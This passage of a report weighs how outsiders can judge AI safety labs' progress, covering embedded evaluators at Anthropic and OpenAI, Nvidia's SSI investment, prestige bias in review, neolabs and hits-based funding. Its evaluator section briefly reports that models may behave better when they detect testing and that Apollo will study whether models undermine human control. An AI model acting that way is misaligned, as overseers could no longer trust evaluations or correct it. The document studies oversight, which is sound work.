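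Many physicists still doubt Microsoft's approach, which depends on the Majorana particles described in the retracted Delft paper. When *Nature* published a new Microsoft paper in February 2025, its editors noted that the results were not evidence that the particles were present in the devices. But DARPA had moved Microsoft into the last phase of the pilot programme that same month. Its experts may have seen convincing data that the critics haven't, or they may have thought a risky approach worth testing. DARPA's decision should somewhat raise an outsider's estimate of Microsoft's chances, but an outsider can't check the reasoning behind it.

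A Stage C like this would be hard to create for alignment. Alignment researchers have no agreed final test, and no equivalent of the calculation that tells physicists roughly how many components a quantum computer needs at a given error rate. Stage B would be much easier to copy. A funder could pay a team to spend a year examining an alignment group's complete plan, including what has to be true for each step to lead to the next. This would test whether the group's work is heading toward its goal, which a review of separate papers tends to miss.

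### Evaluators inside AI companies

Most outside evaluators of AI companies have examined how a finished model behaves shortly before its release, which is a narrower task than judging a research plan. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and the model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

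Evaluators who arrive after an incident can struggle too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They initially had two days at OpenAI, and later invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

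On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would have embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this. The details took longer to work out, partly because both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

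Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic and can see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in what METR publishes but can't veto its findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

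Other evaluators work under tighter limits. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish its review.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, but evaluators can have an interest in the result in other ways. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory.

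Their concern has a well-known precedent. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million to audit its accounts and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron went bankrupt the next year.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists four questions Apollo will examine: whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

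Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will use its tools for looking inside AI models to study them during training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so Goodfire will be partly a supplier.

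Critics said OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

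This restriction could matter a lot. An employee with something alarming to report may not want the company to know about the conversation, and an evaluator who never hears from that employee may not know what to look for. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work but concluded that the programme fell short of the pledge.

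Apollo did get the right to explain publicly what limited its work. This makes the other restrictions less harmful, because readers can give less weight to a reassuring report if they know what the reviewers couldn't see.

The table compares some of these reviews with Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI and with Nvidia's examination of SSI before its investment.

| Reviewer | Interest in the result | Access | Subject | Publication |
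|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Nonprofit that Anthropic chose | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but Anthropic can redact |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Nonprofit that Anthropic chose | Limited | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | OpenAI chose it | Selected models, data and staff | Whether models undermine control | Public reports, including limits on its work |
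| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Supplies tools to OpenAI | Internal models and systems | Models during training | Will publish, but mainly serves OpenAI |
| Open Philanthropy, at MIRI | Possible funder | Papers and long discussions | Research progress and relevance | Published its verdict and reasons |
| Nvidia, at SSI | Shareholder and chip supplier | "Rare access" to research | Whether to invest | Joint statement without results |

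By early December 2026 it was too soon to judge OpenAI's programme by its results. Even if Transluce and Apollo started on the days they announced their work, Transluce would finish near the end of December and Apollo in the middle of March 2027.

### What Nvidia's investment in SSI is worth as a review

Nvidia's engineers are among the few people outside SSI who have seen its research, and they are well qualified to judge whether it needs more computing power. Nvidia's investment is also better evidence than praise from an academic reviewer, because Nvidia put its own money at risk.

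But Nvidia could expect to get some of the money back. Suppose SSI spends $4 billion of a $5 billion investment on Nvidia's chips, and half of that is profit for Nvidia. Nvidia recovers $2 billion, so it is risking $3 billion for a stake that would cost an ordinary investor $5 billion. It can therefore accept worse odds than other investors, which makes its decision to invest weaker evidence that the odds are good.

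Nvidia was also judging whether SSI was a good investment, while the public wants to know whether SSI can make a superintelligence safe. A company with a better way to train AI systems can be a good investment even if it doesn't know how to do that. Nvidia has published nothing about whether anyone examined SSI's safety work or what they thought of it.

### Audits of conduct and reviews of progress

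Embedded evaluators mostly audit a company's conduct. They check whether its models misbehave, whether its safeguards work as it says, and whether it reports incidents accurately. Open Philanthropy instead reviewed MIRI's research progress, assessing how far the research had got and whether it would help.

An organisation can pass an audit of its conduct without being on track to reach its goal, just as a company with accurate accounts can still fail. MIRI would probably have done well in an audit of conduct in 2019, because it had no dangerous products and was fairly candid about its disappointments, but its main project was about to fail. METR could find that every statement Anthropic makes about its safeguards is true without learning whether Anthropic is on track to align a superintelligence.

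Audits of conduct are easier to do well than assessments of a research agenda. Two competent evaluators with the same records should usually agree on whether a monitoring system covered a particular training run, because that is a question of fact. Deciding whether a research agenda is promising depends much more on judgement, so reviewers are more likely to disagree, as they did in the NeurIPS and NIH studies.

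Of the three parts of credibility, an audit of conduct mainly tests honesty, along with competence at running safeguards. Regulators most need this kind of audit, and it would have exposed Theranos quickly. It can also make other evidence more useful, because a funder who knows that an organisation reports accurately can trust its milestones more. But direction needs a separate review, and none of the embedded assessments announced so far would provide one.

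A company may be tempted to claim that a narrow review supports its whole plan. For example, if OpenAI's assessors report that its safeguards worked during a training run, someone could easily present this as independent confirmation that OpenAI's plan for superintelligence is sound. The assessors can prevent this by stating in their reports which questions they did not try to answer.

### Conditions for a sound review

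The best evidence on who should choose and pay reviewers comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. Under the usual system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

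AI laboratories still choose their own evaluators. Too few groups are qualified to make random selection practical yet, but laboratories could pay into a common fund and let someone else pick from a short list. This would matter more for audits of conduct than for reviews of research, where a reviewer's tastes may be a bigger problem than money. A research panel should include at least one person sympathetic to the approach and one who has publicly doubted it. Outsiders learn a lot if the sympathetic member is disappointed or the sceptic is impressed.

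Reviewers need to see failed work as well as successes. When an organisation chooses what to submit, reviewers learn how good its best work is but not what else it tried. They could review the projects the organisation is proudest of along with several picked at random from a complete list.

Reviewers also need time with the researchers, since MIRI's complaint that its papers were hard to understand in isolation was partly fair. But people who spend months together may come to like each other or share assumptions. A funder can reduce this risk by having a second group read only the written work, and by asking all the reviewers for separate written verdicts before they meet.

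The organisation and the reviewers should agree beforehand on the questions and on what would count as a bad result. Open Philanthropy was right to ask Soares to forecast what the reviewers would say, but it would have been more useful to ask what MIRI expected to achieve by 2018 if its approach was working. Reviewers can make such forecasts too. If they do so at every review, funders will gradually learn whose judgement to trust, which they can't learn from a verdict of "unimpressive".

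The published verdict should include any disagreements among the reviewers and a description of what they could not see. An organisation will sometimes have good reasons to remove details, but it shouldn't be able to remove the reviewers' conclusion.

A large laboratory can easily afford outside review. Hiring ten experts for six months to examine SSI's research and safety plans, at $500,000 each, would cost $5 million, or about 0.06% of the $8 billion SSI has reportedly raised. It would be harder to find ten people who understand the work, have no stake in it, and would accept months of secrecy followed by restrictions on working for a competitor. A panel of three or four could still detect an obviously weak programme, but it would be much less reliable at telling a good one from an excellent one.

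## Does a famous founder predict progress?

Outsiders can't read SSI's research, but they can look up the record of Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company. In 2012 he and two colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. Sutskever later helped found OpenAI and led its research.

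A founder's reputation could mean that the founder is able, that the laboratory will easily attract money and staff, or that its present research is going in the right direction. There is fairly good evidence for the first two, but very little for the third.

### How recognition accumulates

In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with American Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit for their work and unknown scientists too little for comparable work. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have plenty receive more and those who have little lose even that.

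The laureates noticed fame affecting who got credit mainly when a famous scientist and an unknown one wrote a paper together or made the same discovery separately. When one physicist was young, it irritated him that famous physicists got the credit for things he had also worked out. By the time of the interview, he thought he was probably getting credit for other people's ideas.

Merton's article on the Matthew effect is arguably an example of it. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), he repeated his earlier admission that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that she should have been his co-author.

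Credit also brings resources. A university with a strong record gets more research money, and its prestige attracts promising students, whose discoveries then add to the record. Merton reported that six American universities had awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but had trained 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel Prizes. Those universities may have taught better, chosen better students or made their students more visible, but we can't tell which from these figures.

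Merton also described a ratchet effect, in which scientists who become eminent rarely lose much of their standing later. A founder can therefore keep a reputation based on an old discovery through many years of poor results.

An outsider can easily count the same evidence several times. Suppose someone treats a founder's fame, a large investment and a list of strong recruits as three independent signs that a laboratory is on track, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Their combined ratio of 8 would raise a 10% estimate to 47%. But if the founder's fame would have attracted the money and the recruits whether or not the laboratory was on track, only the fame should count, and the estimate should rise to 18%.

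### The same paper under different names

Merton retells an anecdote about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was missing from a manuscript he had sent to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. A committee rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning that Rayleigh had written it. Merton adds that almost nothing was known about how often this happened.

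In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested whether an author's fame affects reviewers, using a finance paper that two of them had written. Vernon Smith had won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was early in his career and had 42. Both worked at Chapman University, so reviewers could not be reacting to a difference in institution.

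A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some copies named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some neither. The paper had never appeared online, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it. The main comparison used 313 reviews by people who had accepted an invitation that named no author.

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
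|---|---|---|
| Smith, the Nobel laureate | 23% | 59% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% | 10% |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated particular features of the paper higher, including whether the data supported its conclusions and whether the figures were suitable. The reviewers could not have been trying to please Smith, because he would never learn who they were. The researchers think the most likely explanation is a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to others.

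Smith's name made people more willing to review the paper. Of the researchers who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named him, compared with 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The people who agreed to review a paper by an unknown author tended to be more lenient, which gave Inoua one small advantage.

This was only one paper at one journal, and nobody knows which verdict was correct. A reviewer who can't check everything may reasonably give some weight to an author's record. But these reviewers could read the whole paper, and they were still less than half as likely to want to reject it when they saw a well-known author's name. People who haven't seen any of a laboratory's research have even less evidence to weigh against its founder's reputation.

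Other studies have found smaller effects. At a 2017 conference on web search and data mining, Andrew Tomkins and colleagues sent each paper to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who couldn't. Seeing a famous author's name multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 1.6.

*Matthew* (Azoulay, Stuart and Wang, 2014) studied life scientists who became investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious appointment. It compared citations of articles they had published before the appointment with citations of similar articles by other people. The articles had not changed, so any extra citations presumably came from the author's new status. The increase was 12%, according to MIT News' *How the Matthew effect helps some scientific papers gain popularity*, and it was short-lived, but it was significantly larger for articles of uncertain quality.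 Research towards a safe superintelligence is among the most uncertain research there is, so reputation may influence how people judge it unusually strongly.

### Just above and just below a funding line

If early winners do better later, they may already have been more talented. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) separated talent from the effect of winning by studying a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to researchers with recent doctorates. Committees score the applications and fund the best ones until the money runs out. The lowest-scoring winners and the highest-scoring losers have almost identical scores, so it is largely a matter of chance which of them get funded.

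Excluding the original grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers over the next eight years, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to win a mid-career grant (26% against 10%) and to become full professors (28% against 19%).

But the narrow winners did not go on to publish more papers or receive more citations than the narrow losers, so later committees were not responding to a visible improvement in the winners' research. The first grant itself may have impressed the committees, or it may have given the winners time to write better applications.

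Losers also gave up more often. 40% applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59% of winners. Dividing the overall success rates by these figures suggests that 25% of the losers who applied succeeded, compared with 44% of the winners. If losers had applied as often as winners, and the extra applicants had done as well as the rest, about 15% of losers would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. Giving up therefore explains roughly a third of the gap between losers and winners.

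Other researchers repeated the comparison across 14 funding programmes in Europe and North America and found a much smaller effect. About 20% of narrow winners received later funding, against 18% of narrow losers. The evidence suggested that reviewers did not favour previous winners. The losers had mostly just applied less often. The Dutch programme may be an extreme case, but a long list of grants is still weaker evidence of merit than it seems, because one lucky grant can lead to others.

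### What investors respond to

Investors in start-ups often have to decide before a company has much to show. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017), in *Attracting Early Stage Investors*, ran an experiment on AngelList, a website that matches start-ups with investors. AngelList sent nearly 17,000 emails about start-ups to 4,500 investors. The researchers randomly varied whether each email described the founding team (such as where the founders had studied or worked), the company's early growth, or its existing investors. They recorded who clicked to find out more.

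Bernstein and colleagues found that the average investor responded strongly to information about the team, but not to information about traction or existing investors. Inexperienced investors responded to all three, so investors seem to learn to focus on founders.

Investors may be right to judge a company by its team. The researchers considered whether investors were using the team only as a clue to the quality of the idea. If so, investors who knew the industry should have cared less about the team, because they could judge the idea themselves. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they responded to the team just as strongly as everyone else. Bernstein concludes that investors wanted people who could carry out the idea, and the paper argues that choosing companies by their teams is a rational strategy.

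This applies less clearly to SSI. A start-up whose first product fails can sell something else, so a good team is valuable even if its original idea was wrong. A laboratory whose only goal is a safe superintelligence can change its method, but may take many years to discover that it needs to. The experts in the experiment may also have been as prone to the halo effect as the reviewers of Smith's paper. Clicks measure what interests investors, which may differ from what makes companies succeed.

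A reputation can also help a company succeed by attracting good people. In *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?*, Bernstein, Mehta and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AngelList's job site, which randomly told some job seekers that a start-up had a top-tier investor. Those job seekers showed significantly more interest in the start-up than those who weren't told, especially if it was young, and the extra interest did not come mainly from weak candidates. Telling job seekers that a company had recently raised money made no difference. Nvidia's name may therefore help SSI recruit researchers, apart from what its money buys.

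### Ability and direction

Famous researchers may be unusually good at choosing problems, which is the best argument for trusting them about direction. Almost all the laureates Zuckerman interviewed thought choosing problems well mattered more than skill at solving them, and many said they had learned this from an eminent scientist. Of 55 American laureates, 34 had worked under another laureate when they were young. Merton adds that outstanding scientists often discard papers that don't meet their own standards. It may therefore be sensible for people who can't read everything to start with the work of scientists who have done well before.

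However, these interviews included only winners. Other scientists may have had the same teachers and the same confidence in their taste, then spent 20 years on a problem that led nowhere.

Sutskever's record is good evidence of ability. Besides one major discovery, which alone might have been luck, he helped develop an influential method of machine translation and led research at OpenAI while it built its GPT models. Most of this work made AI systems more capable, but SSI also has to make them safe. His record on safety is much shorter, and the Superalignment team apparently never got most of its promised computing power, so its results are weak evidence of what he could achieve.

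Albert Einstein's career shows that a scientist of great ability can spend decades on an approach that fails. He worked on general relativity from 1907 to 1915 and succeeded. He then spent much of his last 30 years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, but never found one. During those years he was the most famous scientist in the world and had a post in Princeton with no teaching duties. Most younger physicists thought he was on the wrong track because he wouldn't accept quantum mechanics as a foundation. An outsider who relied on his record would have correctly expected the work on general relativity to succeed, but would have expected the same of the unified theory.

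A famous scientist can make it harder for others to try a different approach. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and two other economists published a study of 452 leading life scientists who had died while active. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. They may have stayed away before the death because they didn't want to challenge a dominant figure, or because they expected journals and funders to side with the scientist.

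A famous founder could triple a laboratory's chance of success and still leave it low. Suppose a laboratory succeeds only if it has both an able, well-funded team and the right approach. Suppose also that a famous founder raises the chance of having such a team from 30% to 90%, but the approach has a 10% chance of being right with or without the founder. The overall chance of success then rises from 3% to 9%. That increase could easily be worth paying for, but even a perfect team could not raise the chance above 10%.

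### The neolabs

The neolabs are the clearest current example of investors paying for research talent before there are results. Singh reported in October 2026 that the 29 neolabs in The Economist's count, all founded within two years, had raised a combined $23 billion. At most ten had released a commercial product. Slightly more than half had published code, often for research demonstrations.

Other counts differ because "neolab" has no exact definition. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* counts more than 40, with $40 billion raised over three years. Radical invests in such companies, so it has an interest in making them look successful as a group. A blog post from May 2026, *The Virgin Unicorns*, lists 12 laboratories that had raised more than $29 billion without selling anything. It attributes $16.2 billion of this to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded. If that figure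 is right, Project Prometheus and SSI together raised more than The Economist's total for all 29 neolabs, so The Economist must have left out at least one of them or used older figures.

The table shows six neolabs. Besides Singh's figures, it uses funding reports from Ámbito's *Neolabs*, Philenews' *Αυτές είναι οι 50 πιο επιδραστικές εταιρείες Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης στον κόσμο* (which presents a Forbes list) and AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups* (which relays the Financial Times). The information on departures from Thinking Machines comes from a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2026) reposted.

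| Neolab | Best-known founder | Reported funding | Released | Founders known to have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist | $8 billion | Nothing | Daniel Gross, to Meta |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer | $2 billion | Tinker, a service for customising AI models | Andrew Tulloch, to Meta; Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI |
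| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist | Over $1 billion | Marble, which generates 3D worlds | None known |
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | About $1 billion | No product | None known |
| Flapping Airplanes | Ben Spector, formerly a doctoral student at Stanford | About $1.2 billion | No product | None known |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist | $1.2 billion | No product | None known |

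Fame helps a founder raise money quickly. Discovery Loop reportedly raised $1.2 billion in its first funding round and has 43 staff, or about $28 million per person. But founders don't have to be famous to raise money. Clark (2026), in *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue and eager investors*, opens with Spector's unusual pitch to investors in late 2025, when few people outside his field had heard of him. Flapping Airplanes, which is trying to train AI models with much less data and computing power, seems to be the company that Rojas (2026), in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff*, describes as having no product and a valuation of $6 billion. Investors may therefore be paying for talent or a promising idea, and treating fame as only one sign of it.

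Investors may fund a laboratory for its team, but they can't stop the team from leaving. Thinking Machines raised its $2 billion in mid-2025. Tulloch left that October, and Zoph and Metz followed in January 2026. According to the article Low reposted, large technology companies were offering more than $300 million to hire some AI experts. With offers that high, people might leave a promising laboratory almost as readily as a failing one, so their departure is weak evidence about its research. But after founders leave, their reputations are weaker evidence of what the laboratory can do next.

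The article also quotes Ashu Garg of the venture firm Foundation Capital, who expects the vast majority of neolabs to produce something only incrementally better than what already exists. He thinks a company that does only that doesn't matter.

The founders disagree about which direction is right. LeCun is looking for an alternative to systems based on predicting text, and wants AI to learn how the physical world works. Reflection AI, another neolab, is building open models to compete with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which predict text. More than one approach might lead to superintelligence, but a founder's eminence isn't enough to show that an approach is right when equally eminent founders are pursuing different ones.

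Forecasters don't seem to rank these companies by fame either. In August 2026 FutureSearch estimated when each of six neolabs would first have a model among the world's best. It put SSI first, in 2031, and Thinking Machines at the start of 2032. Discovery Loop came fifth, in 2038, and AMI Labs last, in 2039, although Dean is one of the best-known engineers in computing and LeCun has won the Turing Award, the field's highest honour. The ranges are extremely wide, with Discovery Loop's running from 2029 to never. The forecast may also be unfair to AMI Labs, which isn't trying to build the same kind of model as the current leaders.

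The neolabs are too young to show what share of such companies eventually reach their goals. All six in the table are less than three years old, whereas LIGO took more than 40 years to reach its goal. Selling a product would not show that a company had succeeded, since Cyc had paying customers for decades without reaching its goal.

Even a complete record of The Economist's 29 neolabs might not reveal whether fame helps. Suppose 20 of them have famous founders and nine don't, and that six of the 20 succeed, against one of the nine. The success rates would be 30% and 11%, but if fame made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in favour of the famous founders about 27% of the time. All 29 were also funded, so the record would leave out able researchers whom nobody funds.

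### Looking at the work before the name

Journals and conferences can reduce prestige bias by hiding authors' names from reviewers. Huber and colleagues regard hiding the names of authors and reviewers from each other as the minimum for an unbiased process. Hiding names works less well in small fields, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a paper from its subject and the earlier work it cites.

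Anonymous review also works less well when it is optional. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* examined 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher, IOP Publishing, had begun strongly encouraging authors to leave their names off. Authors with more citations were less likely to submit anonymously, presumably because their names helped them. If most of the famous authors identify themselves, a reviewer can infer that an anonymous author is probably not famous. The policy still slightly improved the chances of less-cited authors.

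A funder choosing between laboratories should give some weight to the founders, because their ability matters, but it can control when reviewers learn who they are. Someone who won't take part in the decision could remove names, employers and prizes from the research plan. Reviewers would read the plan and write down how likely they think the approach is to work. They would then see the names and revise their estimates, giving reasons.

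The change in the reviewer's estimate would show how much weight the founder's reputation carried. Moving from 10% to 15% treats the reputation as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which is easy to defend for a founder with several major discoveries. Moving from 10% to 60% implies a ratio of 13.5, and the reviewer should then be able to explain what in the founder's past makes this particular approach so much more likely to be right.

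Nobody appears to have tested this procedure on AI laboratories. It requires a written plan, and SSI has not published one. Nvidia presumably saw something closer to a plan, but its engineers knew whose work they were looking at. Anonymity would also be nearly impossible for LeCun, who has argued publicly for his approach for years.

When names can't be hidden, a judge can ask what evidence would remain if the founder were unknown. For SSI, very little would remain apart from Nvidia's decision to invest after seeing some of the research, and Nvidia might not have asked to see it if an unknown researcher had been in charge. More would remain for World Labs and Thinking Machines, because customers can try their products, Marble and Tinker. These products are evidence of competence, but they don't show that either company's longer-term research will succeed.

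Some evidence suggests that it helps to ask questions such as whether you would judge an organisation the same way if someone else had founded it. In 1984 the psychologist Charles Lord and two colleagues gave students with strong views on the death penalty a mixed set of studies about whether it deters murder. Students tended to find flaws in the studies they disagreed with, and telling them to be fair made little difference. They became much less biased when the researchers asked them to consider whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. The question about the founder is similar, but it may work less well on someone who already admires the founder.

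Some judges may overcorrect by distrusting famous people. Someone who disregarded Sutskever's record when he left Toronto would have missed useful information about what he could do. The aim is to count the record once, as evidence of ability, and to look elsewhere for evidence about the organisation's direction.

Funders can also change what they tell reviewers and unsuccessful applicants. Bol and colleagues question the common practice of telling reviewers which grants an applicant has already won. They also suggest telling applicants who narrowly miss a grant how close they came, so that good researchers don't conclude that applying again is pointless. They didn't test either idea, but the second would take almost no effort. It could be particularly useful in AI safety, where a small group that narrowly misses its first grant may have few other funders to ask.

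## How should the evidence be combined into a decision?

Someone who has checked an organisation's milestones, papers, reviews and founders still has to decide whether to support it. Funders of AI safety research have made this decision in ways ranging from one person's overall judgement to automated forecasts.

### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained why he would not recommend donating to the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. He had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities that can show how much good they do. Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute.

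Karnofsky (2012) judged the institute's ideas separately from the institute, which hoped to develop a theory of how to give a superintelligent system goals that suit humans. He thought switching on such a system would have more than a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also thought the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals had more than a 90% chance of proving meaningless or irrelevant. If these estimates are right and independent, the theory had less than a 1% chance of both mattering and working.

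Karnofsky also complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute had hardly considered building tools instead of agents. He expected advanced AI to work much like Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to a person. A system administrator disagreed in the comments, explaining that they let their own programs act with as little human input as possible once the programs' answers were reliable. AI companies have since done the same, so the administrator forecast this better than Karnofsky did.

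Karnofsky's doubts about the institute itself have held up better. He found few impressive endorsements, few publications per person, and no clear goals to measure it by, beyond things like designing a new website. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they reasoned unusually well, but they had not tested this by attempting something outsiders would find impressive. In 2009 someone also stole $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget.

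Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, agreed with most of the criticism of how it had been run. He replied he had solved almost every management problem by reading what experts advised, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. When he phoned the institute's own advisers, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Karnofsky said Muehlhauser's response made him think the institute was more likely to improve.

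He also wrote down what would change his mind, such as better achievements or endorsements, and promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. Few funders do this. The institute then knew what evidence he would accept, and he could less easily raise his standards later without anyone noticing.

### Hits-based giving

Four years later Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which began funding MIRI that year. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) said that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would do enough good. By this reasoning, a $1 million grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one that is certain to prevent 500.

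He suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. Katharine McCormick, for example, paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries.

But people remember these examples because they worked. Karnofsky warned in 2012 that people naturally think of organisations with well-known achievements, and so overestimate how well a typical organisation does. To know whether bold grants pay off on average, a funder would also need a list of the bold grants that achieved nothing.

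A funder who gives this way can't insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a case that would persuade outsiders, because the best opportunities may have none of these. Karnofsky also did not want to exclude advice from friends, some of whom he lived with. He tried to compensate by disclosing relationships, looking for the best counterarguments, and relying on staff who knew a subject deeply. These precautions are sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a funder has taken them.

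Karnofsky's support for hits-based giving is consistent with his earlier view of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met relied mainly on the argument that its goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make it the best charity. He rejected this argument in 2012, and so did Yudkowsky. A funder who makes many grants with a supposed 10% chance of success will eventually notice if none succeeds, but nobody can check a claimed chance of one in a billion. A group can also claim that the stakes are a thousand times larger without any new evidence.

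Even if each grant has a 10% chance of success, a funder could see many fail before having good reason to doubt that figure. If the funder makes 20 independent grants, there is a 12% chance that all of them fail. It would take 44 failures in a row for the chance of such a run to fall below 1%. Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes in *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, and offered $1,500 to get it done. For grants towards a safe superintelligence, someone would first have to decide which ones had succeeded.

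A failed grant can also do harm beyond wasting money. ARM Fund, which supports work on AI risk, points out in *Our grantmaking process* that an investor in a start-up usually loses only the investment, whereas a bad grant can be harmful. For example, it might speed up AI development or make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose a grant costs 10 and success is worth 100, measured in the same units. If failure wastes only the money, the grant is worthwhile when the chance of success exceeds 10%. If failure also causes harm equivalent to a loss of 20, the chance must exceed 25%.

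### Comparing organisations with one another

Karnofsky considered one organisation at a time, but a donor usually has to choose between several. Larks, the pseudonymous analyst who found MIRI hard to evaluate in 2019, began publishing comparisons of AI safety organisations in 2016. Larks read the papers each organisation produced that year, judged how much they contributed and whether somebody else would have written them anyway, and compared this output with the organisation's budget.

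Larks criticised Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI for not comparing it with any other group. Larks also thought the review's focus on newer staff could be a mistake, because productive recruits can hide a decline among the original staff. Larks was more impressed by logical induction than Open Philanthropy's reviewers were.

Karnofsky counted the 2009 theft against the institute, whereas Larks doubted that it was much use for comparing organisations. Whether Larks knew of financial mismanagement at an organisation depended mainly on its age and how well Larks knew it, so penalising the best-known ones would be unfair. The same applies to most scandals, since a new laboratory with no known failures may just not have had time for any.

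Judging each year's output against its cost makes organisations accountable, but it favours those whose work comes in publishable pieces. Larks admitted that it also favours older organisations, but argued that most new groups had enough money to build a record over a few years, and that a little more was unlikely to help those that didn't. This argument is less convincing for a project as slow as LIGO.

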